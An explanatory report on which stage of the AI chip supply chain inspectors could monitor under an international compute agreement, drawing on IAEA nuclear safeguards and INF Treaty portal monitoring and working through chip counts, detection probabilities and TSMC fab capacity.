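# Choosing which supply stage to monitor under an international compute agreement

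## What a compute agreement has to count, and how an AI chip is made

A compute agreement is a pact in which states promise to limit the computing power that goes into artificial intelligence. Proposals for one rely on the fact that training the most capable AI systems takes thousands of specialized processors, which only a few companies can make. States that signed would want to check on one another, starting with a count of those processors. Inspectors could count them at the factory that makes them, at the plant that joins them to their memory, or at the data center where they end up. The count differs at each stage, and some stages are much easier to monitor than others.

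No such agreement exists as of December 2026, and treaty inspections of AI chips exist only as proposals. The United States and China have agreed on much smaller things. In September their presidents decided to open a line of communication on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November they met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI. The US Treasury Secretary's account of that meeting, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), includes no limit on computing power. At the same talks Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty text in *An International Agreement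 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but they concede that the political will for it is missing.

### From lithography machine to data center

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models. It starts as a design, and most designs come from American companies, chiefly Nvidia, followed by AMD and Broadcom, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). A design is a computer file, so nobody can use it to count chips.

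The earliest thing worth counting is the lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The older kind uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the newer kind uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints finer features. ASML, a Dutch company, makes every EUV machine.

ASML's customers for these machines include the leading-edge fabs, the factories that make processors on the most advanced production processes. A fab's wafer starts are the number of blank silicon wafers that enter production in a given period. Machines print, etch and coat each wafer in layers until it carries a grid of identical circuits. A saw then cuts the wafer into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. The yield is the share of dies that work well enough to use, and the term also applies to memory and finished packages. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer*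 (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), estimates that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) holds almost 90 percent of leading-edge capacity. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States are the other large makers.

Memory comes from different factories than the logic die. A logic die can calculate far faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked vertically, often eight or twelve high, right beside the logic die. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM.

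Advanced packaging joins the logic dies to the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), theLOGIC dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on a thin, very densely wired layer, which is then mounted on a base that connects it to other hardware. This is the earliest stage at which an inspector could pick up an AI chip as a single object. Before it, the dies and memory are separate and may be in different countries.

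Testing then weeds out packages that don't work. Contract packagers, known in the industry as OSATs, do some of the packaging and testing for other companies. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron then build the working chips into servers, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), which follows one processor down the chain. The servers go to data centers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and produces many of the public numbers on this subject, estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

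The sequence leaves out several inputs listed in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), including design software, specialty gases, light-sensitive chemicals and the machines that etch and coat. Many of these serve the whole chip industry, so an inspector who counted them would learn little about AI.

Logic, memory and packaging are the three inputs that matter most for counting, because every finished AI chip needs all of them. IFP points out that the scarcest one therefore sets the output. Written out:

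$$\text{chips} = \min\left(\frac{\text{good logic dies}}{\text{dies per chip}},\ \frac{\text{good HBM stacks}}{\text{stacks per chip}},\ \text{packaging capacity}\right)$$

In an invented example, a chip needs two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. In one year, the fabs make 2.4 million good dies, enough for 1.2 million chips. The memory makers produce 8 million good stacks, enough for 1 million chips, and the packaging plants could handle 1.1 million. The memory supply therefore limits output to 1 million chips, and 400,000 logic dies go into storage. An inspector who counted only dies would overestimate the year's chips by a fifth, and would also need to know where the spare dies are, since somebody could package them later.

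### Production, stock and use

An agreement could limit computing power in at least three ways. It could restrict how many new chips the world makes, how many chips exist in total, or what anyone does with them.

All three need a unit of computing capacity, because chips differ too much in speed to be counted individually. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of a single Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* sets it at 1,979 teraFLOP per second, or 1,979 trillion floating-point operations (simple arithmetic) per second on 8-bit numbers. Another chip's value in H100-equivalents is its top 8-bit speed, in teraFLOP per second, divided by 1,979. This calculation uses speeds from specification sheets and ignores memory, bandwidth and software quality. Epoch AI cautions that the conversions are approximate and most accurate for training.

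A limit on new production requires a count of flow, the number of H100-equivalents leaving chip factories each year. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes factory inspections that would establish how many chips are produced and whether they follow any agreed hardware rules. A production count does not include chips made before the agreement.

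A limit on the total stock has to deal with those older chips too:

$$\text{stock at year's end} = \text{stock at its start} + \text{production} - \text{retirements}$$

Factory inspections supply one of the three terms on the right. The opening stock has to come from declarations and searches, and retirements need watching because a chip its owner writes off may still work. The draft by Scher and colleagues treats broken chips as working until officials certify their destruction. Chips can also sit in warehouses, where a tour of data centers would miss them. IFP put Nvidia's inventory of H200 chips at about 950,000 in March 2026, assuming the company had sold none of its recent production.

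Scher and colleagues argue that existing chips matter even if new ones will soon far outnumber them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A rough calculation supports this. In January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Suppose 1 percent of those, 150,000, went uncounted, and their owner could run them as one cluster at half their rated speed. The cluster would perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the threshold at which Scher and colleagues would ban a training run, in under two hours. Two other proposals set the ban at 10<sup>27</sup> operations, which would take the same cluster much longer, but still only about 78 days.

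A limit on use is a limit on operations, and chips alone don't settle how many operations anyone performs:

$$\text{operations} = \text{H100-equivalents} \times 1.979 \times 10^{15} \times \text{utilization} \times \text{seconds}$$

Utilization is the fraction of its rated speed that a chip reaches in practice. Scher and colleagues use it to calculate how long a cluster takes to perform a given number of operations, and so which clusters inspectors can ignore. Their draft agreement starts to require monitoring at 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Sixteen H100s at 50 percent utilization take about a week to reach that threshold and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. So they would let clusters of up to sixteen H100s go unmonitored and require every larger one to be in a declared facility.

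To check how chips are used, inspectors have to know what the chips are doing and for whom. Ownership records don't help much, because most of the leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI, for instance, rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) divide verification for export controls into separate checks on where a chip is, who has access to it and what it computes. They suggest the same methods could help monitor an international agreement.

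Under a limit on use, checks on what chips compute are effective only to the extent that monitoring covers the total stock of chips, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). A state could pass every inspection at its declared data centers and break the rules at an undeclared one. Verifying a limit on use therefore requires doing most of a stock count as well.

### Three tasks for the inspectors

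In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) derive three tasks from the principle that wherever enough capacity exists to violate the agreement, that capacity has to be under control. They give each task a standard of success.

One task is to keep new chips inside the regime, which means ensuring that every new chip that could contribute to a violation goes into a monitored facility. The proposed method is to follow each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation, refuse transfers outside the regime by default, and halt production at any fab that inspectors cannot track. Following a chip this way creates a chain of custody, an unbroken record of where it is and who holds it.

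Another task is to find hidden capacity, meaning existing chips that nobody declared when the agreement began. It succeeds when any facility that remains unknown is too small to matter.

The remaining task is to prevent violations at the sites inspectors already watch. The tools for this are cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, checks built into the chips, and reruns of declared work.

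The three tasks differ in what states can do if one fails. If they fail to track new chips, they can halt production, because so few fabs, packaging plants and memory makers exist. If doubts remain about a monitored data center, someone can cut its power. But a hidden data center can't be shut down until someone finds it. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden capacity to fail before the other two tasks, as smaller and smaller data centers become enough for a violation. The eight proposals they compared focus mostly on policing known sites.

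They also point out that a perfect record on new chips would make the search a one-time job, since no chips could join the hidden stock after the agreement began. That is the best argument for putting inspectors in the supply chain, but it depends heavily on the record being perfect, because any leak reopens the search. Koopmanschap and Barten base their claim that their regime for new chips is sufficient on how few suppliers there are today, not on a trial. They analyze only technical feasibility. Their paper doesn't cover consumer graphics cards or how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement, which may well be the harder problem.

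An agreement that caps only new production only has to track new chips. A cap on the total stock also requires searching for hidden chips, and a limit on use requires all three tasks. However good a fab or packaging plant is as a checkpoint, inspectors there help almost exclusively with tracking new chips.

### Four tests for a checkpoint

Computing power is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and produced by a very concentrated supply chain, according to a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, cited by Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*. Those claims describe the chain as a whole, but to choose between its stages, an agreement's designers need to know how each one does on four tests.

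The simplest measure is the number of sites, since every site needs inspectors. There are plenty of figures on firms but few on sites. Akimitsu scores each stage on an index that competition authorities use, which is the sum of every firm's squared market share, multiplied by 10,000. A firm with 90 percent of the market contributes 0.9² × 10,000 = 8,100. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration.

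| Stage | Leading share | Score | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | largest firm, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud infrastructure | largest three firms, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |

These scores are a useful first guide, but inspectors visit buildings, and one firm may own many of them. The cloud row is even rougher because it uses revenue as a stand-in for installed chips. The gap between the number of firms and the number of buildings can also be small, as in leading-edge logic, where Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants support the TSMC process behind most of the AI chips of 2025.

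The next consideration is how hard a site is to hide. A state could cheat by building a site it never reports to inspectors, or by secretly removing chips from a declared one. Large plants are harder to build in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody today could build a secret fab for frontier AI chips, given the complexity and scale involved, whereas a small data center can pass for an ordinary commercial building. Size does not prevent theft from a declared plant, so inspectors there need good records and must know the yield well enough to tell scrapped chips from stolen ones.

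The choice of stage also depends on how long it would take somebody to build the same capacity outside the monitored states, meaning the states that have accepted monitoring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that export controls would lose leverage as manufacturing spread, and the same applies to inspections. Leading-edge fabs cost tens of billions of dollars and need know-how that is hard to copy, as *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* notes, so building that capacity elsewhere would take some years. Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse "in the coming years". Scher and colleagues, however, want a halt that could last for decades, and China already has the beginnings of its own supply chain. A stage that is hard enough to replicate for a five-year agreement could easily be unsuitable for a thirty-year one. Capacity inside the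 monitored states carries a separate risk, breakout, in which a state leaves or violates the agreement and quickly uses what it built up while it was a member.

The last test is how well inspectors can estimate AI computing power from a count at that stage. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic dies. Most of what an inspector counted at a leading-edge fab that year would have gone into phones, laptops and other products. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by IFP, expects AI to take about 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. Those figures cover one process while Epoch AI's cover several, so they can't be read as a single trend, but a wafer count is becoming a better guide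 to AI computing power.

Even at a stage that serves AI almost exclusively, a count can leave the amount of computing power unclear. Nvidia's H200 and its newer B200 use the same type of HBM stack. IFP calculates that, with memory supply fixed, making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s, which together would have delivered 1.7 times the H200s' total processing performance. An inspector who counted every stack correctly could therefore still be wrong about the computing power by that factor. Counting finished packages by model avoids this problem because each model has a published speed.

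## How nuclear safeguards choose where to inspect

For more than fifty years, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have had to choose where to count nuclear material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise never to make them and accept IAEA checks, known as safeguards, on all their nuclear material. Their safeguards agreements all follow one template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153 after its document number.

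Nuclear material, like an AI chip, passes through a chain of plants. Mines and mills produce uranium concentrate. Other plants purify it, enrich it by raising its share of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction), and make it into reactor fuel. Reactors then turn some of the uranium into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate from the used fuel. Bombs need either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium.

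### Strategic points and material balances

INFCIRC/153 directs the IAEA to follow the flow of material with instruments and other techniques "at certain strategic points". Inspectors select these locations while studying a plant's design. Under normal conditions, the information from all the strategic points together must be "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards.

So the points only have to be enough as a set. The word "necessary" also protects the state, because once the two sides have agreed on the points, inspectors on routine visits may go only to those points and to the plant's records.

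These points mostly lie inside plants. A different clause covers the choice between stages of the fuel cycle, which is closer to the choice in a compute agreement. Under that clause, the IAEA must concentrate on stages with material from which someone could readily make a weapon, and do as little as possible elsewhere, provided this doesn't hamper safeguards.

To find out whether anything has gone missing, inspectors need a boundary, a measurement of everything that crosses it and a measurement of what is inside. INFCIRC/153 calls the bounded area a material balance area. The places where inspectors can measure the flow or the stock, such as entrances, exits and storage rooms, are key measurement points, and a strategic point may include one. The arithmetic is simple:

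$$\text{book inventory} = \text{last physical inventory} + \text{increases} - \text{decreases}$$

$$\text{material unaccounted for} = \text{book inventory} - \text{physical inventory}$$

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 60 and ships 50. Its books should show 110. Inspectors measure 108, so 2 kilograms are unaccounted for. If their measurements could be off by 3 kilograms in either direction, nothing may be missing, or a thief could have taken as much as 5. The IAEA therefore has to state the limits of accuracy along with the amount unaccounted for. In a large plant, even a tiny percentage error can be larger than the amount of material needed for a bomb.

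A cheat can exploit measurement error or falsify the books, for example by overstating how much material the plant discarded. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary lists both methods. A chip factory could likewise falsify its books by reporting a lower yield than it had. Seals and cameras back up the accounts by showing whether anyone has touched the material since the last count. If nobody has, it doesn't need to be counted again.

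### Why full safeguards start after the mine

INFCIRC/153 exempts mining and ore processing. Full safeguards procedures begin when material pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment leaves the plant or process stage that produced it. Before that point, a state mostly has to report imports and exports.

There is a good technical case for focusing inspections on stages after mining, because ore is bulky and a long way from being a weapon. The IAEA treats 10 tonnes of natural uranium as equivalent, for safeguards purposes, to 8 kilograms of plutonium. But politics also played a part. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) cites a history of the negotiations, which records that the major uranium and thorium producers opposed safeguards on mines and ore processing. Baker finds that states generally worried more about inspections at the stages where they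 led. Negotiators of a compute agreement should expect Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to have the same concern about the stages they lead.

For chips, the technical case favors starting monitoring at the stage where a product becomes specific to AI, and most leading-edge logic dies in 2025 were not specific to AI. But leaving the early stages unmonitored is safe only if nobody can secretly build plants for the later ones. Unmonitored ore poses no danger in a state without a hidden enrichment plant, and neither do unmonitored logic dies in a state without a hidden packaging plant.

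### How much, and how soon

INFCIRC/153 sets the objective as the timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but gives no figures for either "timely" or "significant". The IAEA supplies them separately. A significant quantity is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The conversion time is the time needed to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb.

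The table combines the quantities and conversion times in the 2022 glossary with the timeliness goals in the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7 days to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 days to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
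| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The timeliness goals set how often inspectors come. A store of separated plutonium needs a check about every month, because whoever diverted it could soon turn it into bomb parts. Fresh low-enriched fuel can go a year between checks. The conversion times rest on the pessimistic assumption that the state already has every other plant and component it needs, tested and ready. Where the IAEA has concluded that a state has no undeclared material or activities, it may allow longer intervals between inspections of the state's declared sites.

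The quantities determine how thorough each check has to be. For accounting checks, the 2001 glossary gives 90 percent as a "high" detection probability and 20 percent as a "low" one. INFCIRC/153 also limits total inspection effort. The yearly limit is 50 inspector-days for a reactor and at least 450 for a larger plant handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent.

To set these caps, the IAEA needed a common unit for materials of very different value, much as a compute agreement needs the H100-equivalent. It used the "effective kilogram", which for uranium enriched to 1 percent or more is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, written as a fraction. A tonne at 4 percent enrichment is 1.6 effective kilograms, and a tonne at 90 percent is 810.

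The IAEA has since moved away from treating all plants of one type alike. It now works out the plausible routes by which a particular state could obtain one significant quantity, and concentrates its effort along them. In the glossary's example, a state takes used fuel from a declared store, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant and makes the metal at an undeclared site. A chip inspectorate could use the same approach. In a state with packaging plants but no leading-edge fab, for instance, it would examine imported dies closely.

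### What Iraq hid next door

Inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites under an INFCIRC/153-type safeguards agreement, but Iraq also had a secret weapons program, partly in buildings next to those sites. Baker writes that Iraq came close to building a bomb and that the program became known only because a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

The IAEA was already formally responsible for all nuclear material in the country, declared or not, but in practice its inspectors checked whether the declarations were correct and had little means of checking whether they were complete. According to Baker, experts say the negotiators left this gap because they expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, they thought a self-contained fuel cycle was beyond most states, and wider access for inspectors looked politically impossible.

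Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody today could build a secret fab for frontier AI chips. This is the same kind of assumption, and it may well be true. But the belief about the fuel cycle was also reasonable at first, and Baker criticizes the negotiators for building a system that was hard to change once that belief stopped being true.

Iran, Libya and Syria, like Iraq, built secret facilities while under agreements of this type. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under these safeguards, although Iraq planned to do so after it invaded Kuwait. Inspections at declared sites seem to have worked well enough that states cheated elsewhere. A well-guarded chip packaging plant could likewise make a hidden stock of older chips the more attractive way to cheat.

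In response, the IAEA began to use powers it already had, such as asking for plant designs earlier and taking environmental samples. Then, in 1997, it adopted the Model Additional Protocol, a template for a second agreement that each state has to accept separately. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) consider the changes after 1991 the most significant in the history of safeguards and say they changed the philosophy of verification.

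A state with an Additional Protocol has to report on its mines, its manufacture of centrifuges and other relevant equipment, and the other buildings on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these places at a day's notice or less. With some restrictions, they can also take samples anywhere else in the country. The protocol therefore partly covers the mines that INFCIRC/153 exempted, though their owners still don't have to keep detailed accounts for inspectors.

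Baker finds no known major failure under the Additional Protocol but calls it nearly untested, because Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons program while the protocol applied to it. The process is also slow. In 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

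Two features of the Protocol would be difficult to reproduce for chips. The first is that inspectors depend heavily on tips. The IAEA has investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities in four countries, and in all except Iraq it started mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. The second is that inspectors can confirm a tip by wiping a surface with a cloth and looking for particles of uranium. Chips leave no such trace, so an inspector who arrives at an emptied data center might find cables and cooling pipes, but nothing that proves which chips were there.

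### Counting missiles at the factory gate

The United States and China, the two states that matter most for a compute agreement, have never been subject to full safeguards. Both are nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, so they offer the IAEA a list of eligible facilities and it selects some of them. The IAEA's conclusions for 2024 therefore cover only "selected facilities" in those two countries and the other three nuclear-weapon states, as reported in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

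The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the better precedent for rivals checking each other's factories. It banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Some missile plants could still make permitted types, so each side wanted to know that no banned missiles were leaving the other's plants.

They used what Baker calls perimeter portal continuous monitoring at three missile assembly plants under this treaty and later under START I. Thirty monitors lived and worked near the plants but never went inside. A fence with sensors or cameras surrounded each site, and anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through one of a few designated gates, with advance notice. The monitors looked at the object, measured it and weighed it, and if they were still unsure what it was, they could X-ray it.

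Counting missiles as they leave a plant is more like counting chips than measuring plutonium is, because missiles and chips are both manufactured items that monitors can count with negligible error. It also protects trade secrets, since monitors learn what leaves the plant but not how the plant makes it.

INF monitors could ignore cars and lunchboxes because a missile would not fit in either. An AI chip fits in a coat pocket, so inspectors at a packaging plant's portal would have to check people as well as trucks. Whether checking people matters depends on how many stolen chips amount to a violation, because people could easily carry out a few dozen but are unlikely to carry out tens of thousands.

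The record of portal monitoring is also weaker than it first appears. New START, the 2010 successor treaty, dropped it, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. Twenty-six years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of violating it by developing and flight-testing a new missile. Baker tentatively credits satellites and other national intelligence tools with allowing an adequate response. A portal covers only one factory, so a state can cheat by using another.

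### How far the comparison with chips holds

Baker's paper is the most detailed comparison of nuclear verification with verification for AI chips. He thinks the main foreseeable problems with verifying AI chips would be no worse than ones that nuclear arms control has managed, provided that engineers develop secure and affordable ways to check what chips do without exposing private data, and that states start with a limited system they can expand.

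Chips are easier to monitor than uranium in some ways. Their supply chain is much more concentrated, and once packaged they are discrete items that can each carry a serial number. Nuclear inspectors already use serial numbers for fuel assemblies, and the US–Soviet treaties used them for missiles. With numbered chips, inspectors can compare lists to check what one plant shipped against what the next received. The identifier has to be hard to copy, though, or a thief could leave a dummy with the right number in the rack.

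In the system Baker sketches, instruments on the chip-making machines would record output, portals would monitor the fabs, and inspectors would pick serial numbers at random and ask a data center to show them the matching chips. He counts at least five layers of defense against a large hidden stock of chips. He presents this as evidence that such a system is feasible, not as a recommendation. He judges some of the layers highly reliable, but only by analogy, as nobody has tried them on chips.

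Fab owners guard their process recipes closely, which is an obstacle to inspection, but nuclear plants had trade secrets too. INFCIRC/153 lets a state keep especially sensitive designs on its own premises, where inspectors can read them but not take them away. Enrichment companies eventually accepted cameras and inspectors near their centrifuges, and fab owners might accept something similar.

Chips lose commercial value within a few years as faster ones replace them, and Baker suggests that storing old chips before destroying them could make theft pointless. That works if the aim is to stop a cheat from overtaking everyone else, but not if the agreement bans training runs above a fixed number of operations, because an old chip still performs as many operations per second as it did when new. It even becomes more dangerous if better algorithms let developers do more with each operation.

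The biggest gap in the analogy is that no number of chips corresponds to one weapon. Physics roughly determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, but the number of chips needed for a forbidden training run depends on which runs the agreement forbids and how long the owner is willing to wait.

### A significant quantity of chips

A figure is still possible, but it has to start from the banned activity. Rearranged, the earlier formula for operations gives the number of H100-equivalents needed, where *C* is the threshold of the ban, *u* the utilization and *T* the time available in seconds:

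$$N = \frac{C}{1.979 \times 10^{15} \times u \times T}$$

At 50 percent utilization, this gives the following quantities for the two thresholds that existing proposals use:

| Ban begins at | Run takes 30 days | Run takes 90 days | Run takes 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 390 | 130 | 32 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> operations | 390,000 | 130,000 | 32,000 |

Baker assumed that a violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. If those were H100s, they would perform about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. His assumption therefore fits the higher threshold but is far too lenient for the lower one.

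The table also shows why the quantity and the timeliness goal for chips, unlike those for plutonium, can't be set separately: the more chips are stolen, the sooner the run finishes. The equivalent of conversion time is the time needed to install the chips plus the length of the run. Inspectors as pessimistic as the IAEA would assume that an empty data center with power and cooling is already waiting, so the total would be mainly the length of the run.

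Detecting a theft doesn't stop the run, either, so a sensible rule is that the interval between checks plus the time needed to find the chips and switch them off must be shorter than the run. If inspectors check every month and states need six months to find and close a hidden site, any theft that goes undetected between checks must be too small to finish the run within seven months. Under a ban at 10<sup>27</sup> operations, the significant quantity is then about 55,000 H100-equivalents, which is enough to finish the run in that time.

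Any chips a state has already hidden reduce that figure. If inspectors think a state may have left 40,000 H100-equivalents out of its opening declaration, another 15,000 would be enough for a violation. If it may have left out 55,000, inspectors can't ignore a theft of any size, and even perfect factory records wouldn't prevent a violation.

The interval between inspections could differ by supply stage, as it does between kinds of nuclear material. Finished chips in a warehouse need only servers and a building before they can be used. Loose logic dies and memory stacks also need a packaging plant, so inspectors could check them less often as long as they are confident that no hidden plant exists.

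Whatever figure the states choose will go out of date. If better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, a figure of 55,000 would have to fall to about 2,000 after three years to give the same protection. The IAEA's significant quantities are the same in its 2001 and 2022 glossaries, although Baker notes that critics think they are too high by a factor of two to eight. An agreement on chips couldn't leave its figures unchanged for that long. INFCIRC/153 is still a useful model because the numbers are outside the treaty text and can be changed without every state ratifying an amendment.

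The significant quantity also determines how much work inspectors have to do. Suppose *M* chips are missing from a declared stock of *N*, and inspectors ask to see *n* chips chosen at random from the list. The chance that they miss the theft is about (1 − *M*/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Baker uses this to calculate the number of chips to examine each year, where *p* is the desired probability of detection and *F* the number of checks a year:

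$$n_{\text{year}} = F \times \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-M/N)}$$

Suppose the declared stock is 15 million H100-equivalents, roughly the world total in January 2026, and each counts as one chip. To have a 90 percent chance of noticing that 55,000 are missing, inspectors would need to examine only about 630 chips a month, or 7,500 a year. With the ban at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the significant quantity falls to 55 chips, and inspectors would need to examine 7.5 million a year, half the stock.

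Random checks of this kind only reveal chips that are on the list but missing from the rack. They can't reveal a chip that was never listed, so the list has to begin where the chips are made.

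## Leading-edge logic fabs

Monitoring could begin at the fabs that make the logic dies. Outside China, TSMC makes nearly all the dies for AI chips. Its production lines also make processors for phones and laptops, so inspectors counting wafers there would still have to work out which ones are for AI chips.

### The fabs outside China

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length in nanometers, and a lower number means a newer process. According to IFP, Nvidia's H200 and Blackwell chips and AMD's MI325X are made on TSMC's 5-nanometer family of processes, which includes its 4-nanometer versions. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7, Amazon's Trainium3 and Microsoft's Maia 200 are made on a 3-nanometer process.

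Much of TSMC's capacity for both processes is at Fab 18 in Tainan, in southern Taiwan. TSMC often uses "fab" to mean a campus of several factories, called phases. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026) lists eight phases at Fab 18, four for each process. The table adds the other sites. Its capacity figures for TSMC are year-end forecasts from the Taiwanese press, as reported in *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026).

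| Site | Process | Status in late 2026 | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Fab 18, Tainan | 5, 4 and 3 nm | Eight phases running | 180,000 at 3 nm (all TSMC sites) |
| TSMC Fab 20, Hsinchu | 2 nm | Two phases ramping up | 90,000 at 2 nm (with Fab 22) |
| TSMC Fab 22, Kaohsiung | 2 nm | Three phases running or ramping up | See Fab 20 |
| TSMC Fab 21, Phoenix | 4 nm | One phase running | – |
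| Samsung, three Korean campuses | 4 and 2 nm | Running | – |
| Intel Fab 52, Arizona | 18A (Intel's newest) | Running | About 40,000 at full capacity |

Samsung and Intel are on the list mainly because of what they could make. Samsung's 2-nanometer customers include Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, but its contract chipmaking business earns about an eleventh of what TSMC does, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*. Intel's outside customers in 2025 mostly ordered packaging.

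Estimates of TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity are rough. TrendForce reported nearly 150,000 wafers a month for the first half of 2026, while TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) gave 160,000 to 175,000 for the second quarter. The newsletter Global Semi Research puts a typical new phase at 25,000 a month, or only 100,000 across the four 3-nanometer phases at Fab 18. TSMC's *fab capacity* page gives a total for all its processes of more than 17 million wafers in 2025, or about 1.4 million a month. Inspectors could therefore ignore most of what TSMC makes, but they would need its internal records to know how much they still had to monitor.

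*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that "fewer than 20" facilities make cutting-edge AI chips. It cites an overview of compute governance and TSMC's list of fabs but doesn't show how the facilities were counted. TSMC's current list has 16 fabs, seven of which process smaller wafers that no leading-edge line uses. The total is about eight if each campus counts as one facility, including all of Samsung's campuses, and close to 20 if each factory at TSMC, Samsung and Intel counts separately, with 14 at TSMC alone.

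The claim holds on either reading, but it will soon stop holding on the second. TSMC built or converted nine phases a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an average of four. Its chief executive said in October 2026 that it had nearly 20 factories under construction, including packaging plants (张, *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of the company's earnings call). TSMC was also considering Texas as a location and discussing a possible role in Terafab, a fab project linked to Elon Musk. The number of campuses, which is growing slowly, matters more to inspectors than the number of factories, because several factories can share one fence and one set of gates.

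Three of TSMC's four leading-edge campuses are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and most states do not recognize as a country. A treaty that includes China would need a special arrangement to put inspectors there. The IAEA has inspected Taiwan's nuclear plants under such an arrangement for decades, although Taiwan is not a member.

### From wafers to chips

Turning a wafer count into a chip count takes two steps, one of geometry and one of yield. The logic die of Nvidia's H100 measures 814 square millimeters, and the wafer is a disc 300 millimeters across. With *d* for the wafer's diameter and *A* for the die's area, a standard approximation is:

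$$\text{dies per wafer} \approx \frac{\pi (d/2)^2}{A} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2A}}$$

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area: 70,686 / 814 = 86.8. But some of those dies would hang over the wafer's round edge. The second term estimates how many by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die: 942 / 40.3 = 23.4. That leaves about 63 candidate dies per wafer, or 630,000 from 10,000 wafers.

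Many of them won't work. Dust and process errors leave defects scattered over the wafer, and their average number per square centimeter is the defect density, *D*. If defects fall at random and any one of them ruins a die, the yield is:

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

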